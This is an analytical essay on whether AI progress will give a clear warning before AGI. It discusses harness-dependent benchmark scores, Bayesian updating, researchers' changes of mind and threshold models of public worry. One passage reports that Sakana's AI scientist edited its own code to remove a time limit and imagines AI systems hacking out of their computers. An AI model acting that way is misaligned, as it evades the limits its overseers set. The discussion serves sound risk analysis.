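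Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows a model the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can keep between them. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward notes that it chose to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The other harness, called a Provider Adapter, also let it retain its internal reasoning from one move to the next. Business Standard describes the standard test as stripping out memory after every move, which is slightly overstated because Astra could keep notes.

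The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, so 62.7% is the figure to use for comparing them. It also guards against a company tuning the set-up to favor its own model, and Live Science notes that rival developers can't use the adapter. But nobody tests people by making them forget their reasoning after each move, so 99.9% may be the fairer comparison with a human.

The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role, since the adapter only preserved reasoning that the model had produced. But a system that learns new games about as reliably as people do under one setup, and fails more than a third of the test under another, has no single score for learning. Constantin also reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch, so some of the published figures changed.

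With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it did not reach 99.9% by brute force. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called it the best model they had ever tested and a "meaningful step change". The foundation still says that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the puzzles are closed and follow fixed rules, while the real world is open-ended.

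Bauschard, who writes about education, called Astra "Proto-AGI". He accepted that it was a major advance in acting on its own and learning quickly, but saw no evidence yet of open-ended invention or of superiority at most economically valuable work. Superiority at such work is part of OpenAI's definition of AGI, and the published results don't establish that Astra has achieved it. Business Standard lists scores of 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows with several steps. These scores don't show whether Astra outperforms humans unless we know how skilled workers would score on the same tests. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which tests paid professional work, would provide more direct evidence, but OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes' report on Astra's two scores (2026).

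The dispute is hard to settle because the two sides barely disagree about what Astra did. They accept both scores but disagree about which one counts and how much else a machine must be able to do to qualify as AGI. Another benchmark would not resolve this, because even if Astra scored 100% with every harness, a sceptic could still consistently say that AGI means more than solving closed puzzles.

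### Three signs that were supposed to come too late

Yudkowsky anticipated this sort of argument in 2017. He argued that researchers would be waiting for AGI itself if they waited until they could see how to build it, until their work stopped feeling difficult, or until an AI struck them as magically clever. Nine years later, the three conditions have fared differently.

Some people now talk as though they can see how to build AGI. Aguirre writes that the heads of the AI companies believe, in private as well as in public, that it is achievable within a few years, and Brockman thinks it may be here. On any strict definition of AGI, they reached this view before it existed, which is earlier than Yudkowsky's argument allows. His own historical example also suggests this is possible, because he says that once Fermi knew everything about the project, he could see how to build a nuclear pile about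 three months before he built it. So this sign can appear before AGI exists, but only to insiders. Other researchers can't check what the insiders know, and they have good reason to discount announcements from people with something to sell.

The difficulty of the work supports Yudkowsky better. He pictured researchers still awake at two in the morning, trying to get a neural network to train properly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that by September 2026, staff at leading AI companies were handing core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and some were handing over all their coding. A researcher from 2017 might well have said that the work would no longer be difficult at that point. But staff presumably spend the time they save on the tasks AI systems still get wrong, which are by definition the hard ones.

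Yudkowsky had noticed an earlier version of this. He asked on Twitter how many years back you would have to go before a single graduate could now do in a week anything the whole field could do then with neural networks. The most common answer was five years. As tools improve, the hard part of the work changes. In the five-domain example, this sign would be a lowest-score rule applied to one occupation, so it will appear at about the time a machine can do the whole job.

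He was mostly wrong about the third sign. He described it as the AI "seeming pretty smart in interaction and conversation", and equated that with AGI. But conversational skill turned out to be separable from other abilities. Chatbots have talked sensibly and impressed many people for years, while failing at long projects that a competent adult could finish. Kamradt was very impressed by Astra, but his foundation declined to call the result proof of AGI.

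A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that the condition requires the cleverness to feel magical, and that researchers stop finding a feat magical once they know how to engineer it. But then the condition might never be met, even by AGI, so it wouldn't help predict timing.

The prediction that these signs would arrive only with AGI therefore holds for one of the three. The other two have now appeared to some degree, and the argument continues. That is better evidence for his broader claim that every sign would be open to dispute.

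### Generality is not the same as danger

McCluskey had in mind a warning about danger as well as ability. A single threshold can mark both only if they arrive together, which they don't necessarily do.

If the invented machine instead scored 180 at coding and 20 at everything else, its average would be 52 and it would fail every rule in the table. But if it were good at breaking into computers, someone could use it to shut down a hospital. Astra is a broad system with a skill of this kind. According to Business Standard, OpenAI says the model can find unknown vulnerabilities and build working attacks against well-defended systems largely by itself, and during testing it found and used two previously unknown flaws in Google's V8 browser engine. OpenAI has restricted the model's most dangerous abilities to a small group of vetted users. None of this depends on whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar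 game, and a model with the same skill but no general knowledge would need much the same restrictions.

Conversely, a machine could reach 100 in all five domains and be no more dangerous than an ordinary person. Almost every adult has general intelligence, and few threaten civilisation. In one of McCluskey's scenarios, a future chatbot passes a rigorous Turing test, in which skilled judges fail to tell it from a person, but it isn't smart enough to do anything dangerous. In a variant, it applies for remote jobs at technology companies and gets them about as often as people do, but can rarely hold one for more than a few weeks. He feared that policymakers would take this as proof that humans have abilities software can't match. They would be concluding that AI was safe when they had learned only that the machine was weak at long projects.

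Aguirre places the danger in the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He argues that "Tool AI" can be extremely capable without combining all three, as long as engineers keep it as controllable as its capability demands. He is probably right that the combination deserves special concern, since a system with all three can pursue a goal across many fields without anyone directing it. The computer-attack case shows that the combination isn't the only danger. Aguirre agrees that AI tools can be highly disruptive, but thinks governments can manage those risks as they manage the risks of other powerful technologies.

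Scale also matters, but ability profiles don't measure it. A machine as capable as one engineer could do the work of one engineer. A million copies working day and night at many times human speed could have very different effects, even though each copy would get the same ability scores.

One response is to watch for a particular dangerous ability instead of general intelligence. Aguirre writes that AI as competent as human researchers at AI research would cross a critical threshold and probably set off runaway progress. That threshold is narrower than AGI, and the prospect of runaway progress explains why it matters. The original problem remains, because research is also a bundle of tasks, which is why Anthropic's figures can be 80% or 26%, but people would have fewer tasks to argue over.

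### When a vague threshold is good enough

Many useful thresholds are vague. Nobody can say exactly when dusk ends, but near the equator it hardly matters, because full darkness follows soon after sunset. Similarly, if AI passes every plausible version of human-level intelligence within a short time, people could never agree on a definition and still agree on roughly when to act.

In the invented example, the answer depends on how fast the weak domains improve. Suppose that the scores for long projects and learning new tasks each rise 30 points a year. The score for long projects reaches 100 after 16 months and the score for learning after two years, at which point the machine passes every rule in the table. At five points a year, the machine takes twelve years to pass the last rule, and throughout that time people can correctly give different answers about whether AGI has arrived, depending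 on which rule they use.

Some evidence supports the quick version. AI systems are improving rapidly at AI research, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites tentative extrapolations in which they automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Long projects are among the tasks today's systems do worst, so if the extrapolations hold, AI would meet the strict definitions fairly soon after the loose ones. However, the extrapolations assume that recent trends continue, and progress on research tasks is weak evidence of progress on laundry or surgery, which HLMI also covers.

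In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers, Grace and colleagues found that the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans across all professions two years after HLMI, and a 60% chance after thirty years. These estimates concern what happens after the strictest threshold, so they aren't direct evidence about the gap between loose and strict ones, but they do suggest that many researchers expect slow progress. McCluskey put a 15% chance on a scenario in which AIs overtake people in one field after another over several years, at a pace that is hard to measure. He expected this to produce "massive confusion" about whether to be alarmed, and the argument over Astra looks much like that.

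Uneven progress also makes the strict definitions worse alarms than they first appear. Someone replying to Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a machine which already matches people at one ability will keep improving at it while acquiring the others. If every score in the example rises by ten points a year, learning new tasks reaches 100 after six years, when coding is at 220 and mathematics at 240. An alarm set to the lowest score would go off only when the machine was already far beyond human level at most things.

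That is a reason to use the earliest plausible version of the threshold, but the drawback of doing so depends on how far apart the versions are. If the strictest version is met two years after the loosest, people who act early will have taken precautions for two years longer than they needed to. If it is met thirty years after, they will have spent decades warning of something that most of their colleagues could see had not happened, and fewer people will listen the next time. Brockman may well be right that the date will be obvious in hindsight, but researchers have to judge whether the gap is short or long before they have that hindsight.

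## How a new result changes a researcher's private belief

Two researchers can watch the same machine pass the same test, reach different beliefs about how near the danger is, and both be reasoning correctly. How much each should change their belief depends on how strongly they expected the result. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the exact amount.

### The rule and two results

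Let *D* be the claim that dangerous AI is near, and let *E* be a new result. The result could have come about with danger near or without it. A researcher's new belief is the share of the total chance that belongs to the first possibility:

P(*D* | *E*) = P(*E* | *D*) × P(*D*) / [P(*E* | *D*) × P(*D*) + P(*E* | not *D*) × P(not *D*)]

P(*D*) is the researcher's belief, before the result, that danger is near, and P(*D* | *E*) is her belief after it. P(*E* | *D*) is the chance of the result if danger is near, and P(*E* | not *D*) is its chance if danger is not near.

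Suppose a researcher believes there is a 20% chance that danger is near. A machine then does something that had a 0.9 chance of happening if danger is near and a 0.6 chance if not. Weighting these chances by her initial belief gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so her belief rises only to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.48), or 27%. If the chances had been 0.5 and 0.05, the products would be 0.10 and 0.04, and her belief would rise to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.04), or 71%.

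The second result moves her further because it was ten times as likely with danger near as without it, while the first was only one and a half times as likely. Even if the first result had been certain with danger near, her belief would have risen only to 29%, because the result was fairly likely without danger too. To get from 20% to even odds, she needs a result that had at most a 25% chance of happening without danger near. So a result can alarm people only if it was unlikely without danger near. It must also have been more likely with danger near, since a result that was equally unlikely either way is not evidence for either view.

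A researcher's belief after a result also depends on their belief before it. The second result raises one colleague's probability from 5% to 34%, but another's from 1% to only 9%. An event that lifts nine in ten researchers above a fixed level therefore has to be very surprising to the sceptics among them.

### What she should expect to believe later

The result may also fail to come, and that is evidence too. In the first case there is a 34% chance that it doesn't, and her belief then falls to 0.02/0.34, or 5.9%. Averaging the two outcomes by their chances gives

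0.66 × 27.3% + 0.34 × 5.9% = 20%,

which is where she started. This holds for any numbers. P(*E*) × P(*D* | *E*) is the chance that danger is near and the result comes, and P(not *E*) × P(*D* | not *E*) is the chance that danger is near and the result doesn't come. If danger is near, exactly one of those is the case, so the two chances add up to P(*D*). Her expected future belief equals her present belief.

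If a researcher is certain that a result will come, her belief now should already equal her belief afterwards, because she has no other outcome to weigh. If she is also certain that the result will worry her, she should be worried already. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) applied this point to people who became much more frightened after trying GPT-4. Their added fear made sense if the model was better than they had expected, but if they had expected it to be that good, they needed some other reason for it.

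Carlsmith also pointed out that a good reasoner can sometimes predict which way she will change her mind, contrary to a common misreading. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure of becoming more confident. The likely rise in confidence is small, and a small chance of a much larger fall balances it.

The rule limits how likely a researcher can think a large rise in her belief is. A belief can't have more than a 50% chance of ever doubling, or more than a 10% chance of growing tenfold, because otherwise those rises alone would put the average of her possible future beliefs above her present one. A researcher who puts the danger at 10% can therefore give at most a one-in-four chance to any alarm that would take her to 40%. A field of researchers who reasoned this way could still have a fire alarm, but they couldn't be confident beforehand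 that one would come.

The same limit applies to waiting for respectable opinion. Carlsmith imagines someone who will keep her probability of AI doom, meaning an existential catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals, below one in a thousand until the argument for it has passed proper peer review. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that a peer-reviewed paper making the argument will appear in the next few years, and that it would raise her probability above 1%, her probability should be above one in a thousand today.

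### Why people break the rule

Carlsmith thinks the usual trouble is that people reason abstractly about future machines but react emotionally to present ones. He compares them to young men leaving for a war. The men might have said, if asked, that the trenches would be horrible and that some of their friends would die, but they didn't feel it until they got there.

His worked example uses GPT-6, which did not exist when he was writing. Suppose you are 80% sure that it will be "scary smart". If it is, you will put the chance of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But the model is still far off and you don't feel alarmed, so you guess 20% and 10% for the two cases, which gives 18%. Then the model comes out, it is as smart as you predicted, and your estimate jumps to 50%. In principle, somebody could take money from you by betting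 on the difference.

Carlsmith noticed that he had done something similar. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would be built by then at 65%. Together these implied that, if he saw such an AI built, he would put the chance of catastrophe at about 8%. He realised he would be much more worried than that, and soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

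It is sometimes reasonable to expect that you will become more worried. Suppose, in an example credited to Katja Grace, that you are in a boat and 80% sure there is a waterfall two miles down. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. A mile down, there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10%. Similarly, a researcher who thinks AGI is likely but probably harmless should expect to grow somewhat more worried as AGI approaches. But the rise in the example is only two percentage points, so a passenger who jumps to 50% on seeing no sign has either learned something else or made a mistake earlier.

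When a new result alarms a researcher, the mistake may be the new fear rather than the earlier calm. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will rise sharply once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise it now. Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self about AI because that self will have seen more. This is reasonable if the extra fear comes from new facts, but less reasonable if it comes only from the facts being vivid.

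Bayes' rule also describes someone who has already thought through everything she knows. No researcher has done this, so researchers can change their minds by thinking more about what they already know, as well as by seeing new results. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that a person may be able to hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, in which case her estimate depends partly on which part she is thinking about.

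### Why the first impressive feats alarm so few people

Yudkowsky argued that machines first master the tasks people most overrated, which he called adverse selection. His point makes it easier for a researcher to justify staying calm about a new result. If a program did something impressive in 1974, the likely reason was that the task could be done with a shortcut, since AI in 1974 was not very good.

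Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose researchers list twenty feats. If AGI is near, a machine is certain to manage any given one within a few years. If AGI is far off, each feat has an independent 5% chance of being achieved by a simple trick. A researcher who starts with a 20% belief that AGI is near, picks one feat beforehand, and then sees a machine do it should raise her belief to 83%. If she hears only that machines have managed at least one of the twenty, she should raise it to just 28%, because there is a 64% chance of that happening through simple tricks even if AGI is far off. If she also hears that machines still can't do the other nineteen, that is evidence that AGI is far off.

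In the 1970s, some scientists suggested that a machine that could beat people at chess would be truly intelligent, according to Scott Alexander's 2024 Astral Codex Ten post *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Yudkowsky concluded that people had learned a little about progress in AI, and rather more about how far a program could get at chess with methods that had little use elsewhere.

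After reading how DeepMind had built AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, Yudkowsky thought its methods were fairly general ones applied to a particular game. He took this as a sign that existing techniques would go further than he had expected, though not all the way to AGI. How a machine wins is therefore part of the evidence. If advanced AI were still far off, a win by brute-force search would be quite likely, but a win by general learning would be less so. People could still argue in public that Go had turned out to be easy, and Yudkowsky admitted that nobody knew how many years' warning the result gave.

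The argument explains less about ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar games on which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with one harness in September 2026. A trick for one game helps little when the next game has different rules, and the same model also finds flaws in software. A researcher who favors the calm reading can still say that closed puzzles with fixed rules were easier than they looked. That may be true, but the explanation now has to cover a much wider range of ability than it did with Deep Blue.

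Alexander thinks the same thing happens with signs of danger. In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana reported that its "AI scientist" had edited its own code to remove a time limit. The one person Alexander could find who had looked into it closely explained that the coding tool shows a language model an error and asks for a fix. The error was that time had run out, so the model removed the limit. This explanation rightly makes the event much more likely under the calm view. But every machine has some mechanism, and once people understand it, it tends to look like search or statistics. On Astral Codex Ten, he imagines a future in which everyone knows that AI systems sometimes try to hack their way out of their computers, and everyone leaves the problem to cybersecurity specialists.

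Alexander noticed that any single advance looks like a mere trick, while a long run of them makes sceptics seem to keep changing their standard. A simple calculation supports this. If a result is one and a half times as likely when danger is near as when it is not, it raises our researcher's belief from 20% to only 27%, and she can reasonably ignore it. Five such results, if independent, raise it to 65%. If she ignores each one and goes back to 20%, she ends up badly wrong through a series of small mistakes. Real results are rarely independent, since one improvement in language models can produce several of them, so the combined increase would be smaller.

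A researcher can be surprised by a result only if she had expectations beforehand. This is why Yudkowsky gave so much weight to his conference panel's silence, which he took as a sign that the panellists had no model of progress. One panellist did predict that Winograd schemas would remain unsolved for two years, at a time when programs were scoring 50 to 60% on them. A breakthrough a few months later fell short of 80%, so the prediction still held, but the panellist was probably more nervous about it.

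Another possible explanation for the silence is that the panellists had predictions but did not want to be proved wrong in public. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was in the room, and by Yudkowsky's account the panellists knew that he might have his company do whatever they named.

### What moved Hinton and Bengio

Some researchers have changed their minds a great deal. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the foundational work on neural networks, left Google in the spring of 2023. He said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023).

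For 49 of his 50 years in the field, Geoffrey Hinton believed that brains were better than digital minds. When Lazarus (2023) asked him what had changed, in *The godfather of AI*, Hinton said that PaLM, a Google language model, had shocked him by explaining why a joke was funny. He also now thought that digital minds have an advantage over brains, because thousands of copies of a model can run at once and share whatever one of them learns, whereas people have to teach one another slowly. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton told a conference the same month that models have far fewer connections than a brain but hold a thousand times as much knowledge as a person.

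The joke was a new result, and presumably an unlikely one on Hinton's old view. The Next Web (2022) reported in April that Google's researchers had written the jokes themselves to make sure they were new, so copying is a poor explanation for the result. But that was about a year before Hinton spoke out, so either his change of mind was less sudden than it sounded or he kept it to himself for a while. His point about copies is an argument, much of which anyone thinking about copying software could have made decades earlier. He seems to have changed his mind partly because of evidence and partly through reflection.

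It is also hard to measure how much a result changes a researcher's belief. When Lazarus pressed Hinton for the chance that AI would wipe out billions of people, Hinton didn't want to give a number. Then he said that with two alternatives and very little understanding, you should say 50%. That rule would have produced the same answer before PaLM, so the number doesn't show how much PaLM changed his belief.

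Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern neural networks, gave a fuller account in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023). He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on losing control of AI and understood the argument, but he kept working much as before because he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by its command of language, which he had not expected at all.

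Then GPT-4 showed progress at deliberate reasoning, probably with little change in design beyond more computing power, longer training and more or better data. Bengio had argued in his papers that such reasoning needed ingredients that were still missing, so his calm view had made this result unlikely. He had also spent two years on a method that might supply those ingredients. He was now 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He read more about safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

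This is close to what Bayes' rule recommends. Bengio had a definite view, and he changed it when a prediction based on it failed. Carlsmith had already expected rapid improvement, so the same models, which were strong evidence for Bengio, were weak evidence for him. He suspected that his mistake had been to worry too little beforehand.

Bengio found changing his mind slow and painful. According to TIME, it took him all winter and much of the spring. He describes how hard it is for researchers to accept that work they thought was good for the world might be destructive, and how easily they find comfort in reassuring arguments. A researcher in that position has a motive to judge that every new result would be likely even if those arguments were right.

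Yudkowsky could accept both stories, because he claimed that no sign would move everybody at once, and AlphaGo had shifted his own views too. Bengio himself was puzzled that his colleagues disagreed so strongly. The two cases show that disputable evidence can change an eminent researcher's mind, but they don't show how often this happens, because people hear much more about famous scientists who change their minds than about obscure ones who don't.

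### Naming an alarm in advance

If people explain away each result after it arrives, one remedy is to have them commit themselves beforehand. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested asking machine-learning researchers what their personal fire alarm would be, or what they were confident AI would not do within some number of years. Another suggested asking how much warning the alarm would give. The example of the twenty feats gives a good reason to ask in advance, since the researcher's belief was 83% after AI achieved a feat chosen beforehand, compared with 28% after she heard that it had achieved something on a long list.

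The record of such commitments is thin and not very encouraging. In *AI safety* (2023), a post he wrote while working at OpenAI, Scott Aaronson called for people to name their alarms and the response to each. Two of his own earlier alarms, the first use of chatbots for academic cheating and the first suicide of a depressed person after talking to one, had already happened. He described himself as full of worry, but he had declined to sign that spring's open letter calling for a six-month pause. He then listed five more alarms, including a chatbot that helps a terrorist make a weapon and a child who dies because of a chatbot's medical advice.

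Most of these are poor alarms about superintelligence, though they may be useful warnings of harm. Students were almost certain to cheat with chatbots even if the calm view was right. One of Aaronson's commenters rewrote his list with email and internet search in place of the chatbot, and asked what anyone should have done about those. But Aaronson also wanted alarms for other purposes. If people agree that some behaviour is unacceptable, and the trend across earlier models suggests that the next one will be capable of it, they have a clear case for delaying that model, even if nobody's belief about doom has changed.

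Hinton may have had a personal alarm and heeded it. In a later podcast he said that explaining a joke "had always been a criterion for me" of whether a machine really understands, according to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*. But he was recalling this after the event, and someone who had dropped his criterion when a machine met it would be less likely to mention it. Chess and Winograd schemas were public criteria, and researchers mostly dropped them. In *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a rationalist forum author prompted by Carlsmith tried a stricter method, writing down predictions for the next year or so and how to update if they turned out wrong.

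A researcher shouldn't treat a named alarm as a binding promise. If she says that a machine winning at chess will raise her estimate to 71%, and it then wins by brute search, she is right to raise it by less. She can avoid much of this problem by specifying the method as well as the feat, for instance by requiring that the system wasn't built specially for the task. She should also be free to raise her estimate by more than she said she would. Carlsmith advises people who find that their old estimate was far too low to say "oops" and change it, without trying to stay consistent with it.

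The exercise is useful even if the alarm never rings. Suppose a researcher's current belief is 20%, and she sees an even chance of a machine passing her test within two years. She expects to move to 60% if it passes and 10% if it fails. Those two figures average 35%, but the average should match her current 20%. At least one of her four numbers is wrong, and she can work out which without waiting two years.

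## How private worry becomes public worry

A researcher who has raised her estimate of the danger still has to decide whether to tell anyone, and McCluskey's definition counts only worry that people voice.

Whether she speaks depends partly on how many others have spoken. Suppose, with invented numbers, that speaking out is worth 1,000 times her probability that danger is near, and that the embarrassment counts 200 against it, minus 2 for every colleague who has already spoken. If she puts that probability at 10%, speaking is worth 100 to her, so she waits until 51 colleagues have spoken. If a new result raises her estimate to 15%, she waits for only 26. But if only 20 have spoken so far, she stays silent both before and after the result, and nobody can tell that her estimate has risen.

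People can also become freer to speak while their beliefs stay the same. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that Geoffrey Hinton said he had left Google so that he could talk more freely about the harms AI might do. His resignation made his worry much easier for others to hear, but it added no evidence about AI beyond what he already knew.

### A hundred people in a square

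In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled choices of this kind, whose costs and benefits depend on how many other people make them. His main example is a riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others they would have to see rioting before they joined in.

A hundred people are standing in a square. Each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all hundred are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had instead had a threshold of 2, the first person would still have broken the window, but nobody would have joined.

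The two crowds differ only in one person's threshold, by one point, yet a newspaper would describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens who looked on while a troublemaker broke a window. Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

The same thing can happen with worry. Suppose two fields each have a hundred AI researchers, and each researcher has a threshold for saying publicly that advanced AI frightens them. In the first field the thresholds run from 1 to 100, so nobody speaks. The second field is identical, except that the researcher whose threshold would be 2 has a threshold of 3. Then a machine does something alarming, and every threshold in both fields drops by one. The first field's thresholds now run from 0 to 99, and all hundred researchers end up saying they are worried. In the second field, only one does.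 Under McCluskey's rule, the event counts as a fire alarm in the first field but not in the second, although it had the same effect on each person in both.

A field that stays silent may even be more frightened than one that speaks out. Suppose that everyone in a third field would speak only after twenty others had. An event that halves this number has moved each person by ten points rather than one, but nobody speaks, because everyone is still waiting for ten others to go first.

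The event that sets people talking also doesn't have to be the one that worried them. In the second field, if one more researcher's threshold fell from 2 to 1, he would speak and the other 98 would follow. A retirement or a dinner party could lower his threshold that much. Anyone looking for the event that "causes" the alarm, as McCluskey's wording requires, would then identify the retirement or the dinner party, even though it wasn't what worried the researchers.

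A person's threshold depends on both how worried they are and how much they could lose by speaking. Granovetter expects teachers without tenure to need more colleagues on strike before they join than equally angry teachers with tenure would. A terrified junior researcher and a mildly uneasy professor might therefore have the same threshold, and if both spoke up, observers couldn't tell from that alone who was more worried.

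The example exaggerates how delicate real groups are, because it assumes that everyone can see everyone else and counts correctly. If one of the researchers with a threshold of 2 mistakenly thought that two people had spoken, the gap would close and the whole field would follow. Small gaps probably close like this often. A gap of twenty is harder to cross by accident, and a field could easily have one if, say, nobody at the large companies felt free to talk until their bosses did.

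### What people do when a real alarm rings

Yudkowsky thought that only something like a fire alarm, which makes it common knowledge that reacting is acceptable, could end this sort of silence. Katja Grace's essay "Beyond fire alarms" (2021) disputes this at length. She accepts that embarrassment makes people less cautious, and she has no firm view on whether AGI will have an alarm. She objects that even fires don't have alarms of the kind he describes.

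People often ignore fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a smoke alarm rang as well, and the person sitting among actors stayed put, while the person who was alone jumped up. In another filmed experiment, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do, and moved quickly once a person in a vest did. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, all of them in the restaurant. Some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals although they could see smoke and hear alarms, but Grace isn't sure how well supported that explanation for the deaths is.

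She also objects on logical grounds that if people sometimes stay seated when an alarm rings, and everybody knows this, then a person who hears one can't be certain that the others consider leaving acceptable, so there is no common knowledge that it is. She is right about common knowledge in the strict sense, but people can act on much less. In Granovetter's model, a person only needs to see enough others moving. An alarm that gets a few people up most of the time could therefore empty a building without common knowledge.

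Grace thinks fire alarms work in several simpler ways. They wake people who are asleep, which she guesses is most of the benefit, and they are unbearably loud. In a school or a dormitory, they also mean that someone in authority will make a fuss if you stay. And they give a cautious person something to point to besides her own judgment, so she can get up to check without looking foolish, as she might if she only thought she smelled smoke. Likewise, a researcher might find it easier to ask whether a colleague has seen the latest model than to say that AI seems scary to her.

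Most of these effects come in degrees. A piece of evidence can make speaking a little less embarrassing for a few people without freeing everyone to speak at once.

Grace finds the same gradual pattern with other dangers. American authorities began banning chemicals that damage the ozone layer after a 1976 report from the National Academy of Sciences, but smaller groups had worried earlier. Concern about recombinant DNA had spread from a handful of people before scientists held the Asilomar conference, and opposition lasted until the end. Even Hiroshima, the nearest thing to an unmistakable signal, did not make Japan surrender before the second bomb fell three days later. Her cases show that people can become cautious without an alarm, but not how often they do so in time.

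### Other reasons to sit still

The "fear shame" hypothesis, as Grace calls it, is that people hide their fear to avoid looking silly. She finds it plausible because she has felt embarrassed to wear a heavy-duty mask when nobody else did, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seems.

Groups may be right to react less than individuals do. Three people who are each unsure about some smoke have more information between them than one person has, and if none of them finds it alarming, perhaps it isn't. Some people also panic too easily when alone, and company may rightly hold them back.

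Embarrassment at being watched also doesn't easily explain the results of an earlier experiment by the same psychologists. People who heard someone having a seizure in another room were slower to help when they thought others could hear it too, even though those others could not see what they did. And when the psychologists questioned people who had ignored the smoke, none admitted to having suppressed a fear of fire. They said they had thought it was steam, smog or, in two cases, a truth gas meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly.

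People also freeze when there is nothing to fear. Grace guesses that it would be about as hard to leave a room full of people filling in forms if hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window. She finds it similarly hard to correct a professor's equation or to be the first to dance. So people may find it hard to stand out in general. One possible explanation she likes is that a person who gets up is implicitly asking the others to follow, and it is humiliating if nobody does.

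This last idea can be tested. Suppose someone gets up and says, "I'm just going outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person." If people are ashamed of fear, saying this should make leaving harder, because she has admitted she is afraid. If they are afraid of trying to lead and failing, it should make leaving easier, because she has told the others they needn't come. Grace's intuition is that it would make leaving easier.

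If she is right, researchers may keep quiet about AI because speaking up sounds like demanding that their colleagues change what they are doing. A frightening new result would not remove that difficulty, but a way to express worry without demanding anything might.

People do talk to each other about possible dangers. Grace describes a group of colleagues in a foreign city who heard a loud bang. They joked about bombs, and when the only replies were more jokes, they moved on. She thinks they were quickly exchanging views and happened to settle on calm. If somebody had answered seriously, the next remark could have been more serious still. Once a few people are openly worried, they can also form a side whose members approve of each other for sounding alarmed. Some people will then be embarrassed to sound too calm.

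### Which objections stand

Grace's practical advice differs from Yudkowsky's. People whose best guess is that nothing needs doing about AGI should not act merely because no alarm is coming. They should ask whether they would be embarrassed to voice deep concern among their present associates, and adjust for that. Groups can also make speaking easier. Grace suspects that people would respond to an alarm better in a hundred rooms of five than in one hall of five hundred, because some of the small groups would leave and the rest might see them go. Institutions should write cautious policies long before an emergency, when doing so doesn't make them look frightened. Anyone who thinks alarms matter should build one by choosing a measurable benchmark and getting respected authorities to agree beforehand on what to do when AI reaches it.

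Some readers were unconvinced. One argued that alarms may well be rare for most dangers, but that this is bad news, because common knowledge takes a lot of effort to create and nobody has made that effort. This reader cited COVID-19, Chernobyl, the Challenger disaster and global warming as evidence that people coordinate poorly without common knowledge. These cases do show that gradual discussion can fail, but not that it failed for lack of common knowledge. By Grace's account, concern about COVID-19 rose and fell in waves, and people never came close to agreeing on what to do.

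Another reader fairly pointed out that some of the people Grace found on Twitter who ignored alarms may have been ignoring drills. Someone who hears the same bell every day has learned that it means nothing, which is different from being too embarrassed to leave.

A third reader expected that a group of ordinary people, without actors, would respond properly to a fire alarm. The reply quoted the original smoke study, in which only three of the 24 people in such groups reported the smoke. But that study had no alarm, so it doesn't show how people would have responded to one. The filmed rerun had an alarm, but the footage shows only a person surrounded by actors. The claim that alarms fail to get a group of real strangers to act therefore rests mostly on anecdotes.

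A further reply was that everyone has some experience of fire, so an alarm reminds them what fire does and how to respond. Nobody has any experience of AGI. This seems to me the most difficult point for anyone hoping to build an AI alarm, because people would have to learn what the alarm meant before it went off.

Grace's central objection still holds. Private worry can become public without one event that everybody understands in the same way, because a few people who speak first can make it easier for the next few. Yudkowsky's pessimism is still partly justified, because in Granovetter's second crowd one person went first and nobody followed. Grace herself thinks this gradual process will probably produce agreement on AI too late.

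### Years or weeks

In a 2020 forecast recorded by Ought, Rohin Shah expected most AGI researchers to agree with safety concerns 1 to 10 years after the first warning shot. He thought a striking failure or an excellent paper would first make the concerns prominent among influential researchers, and the rest of the field would pick them up over the next few years. He had seen concerns about fairness and bias become mainstream quite quickly, but admitted that he had fewer examples than he would have liked.

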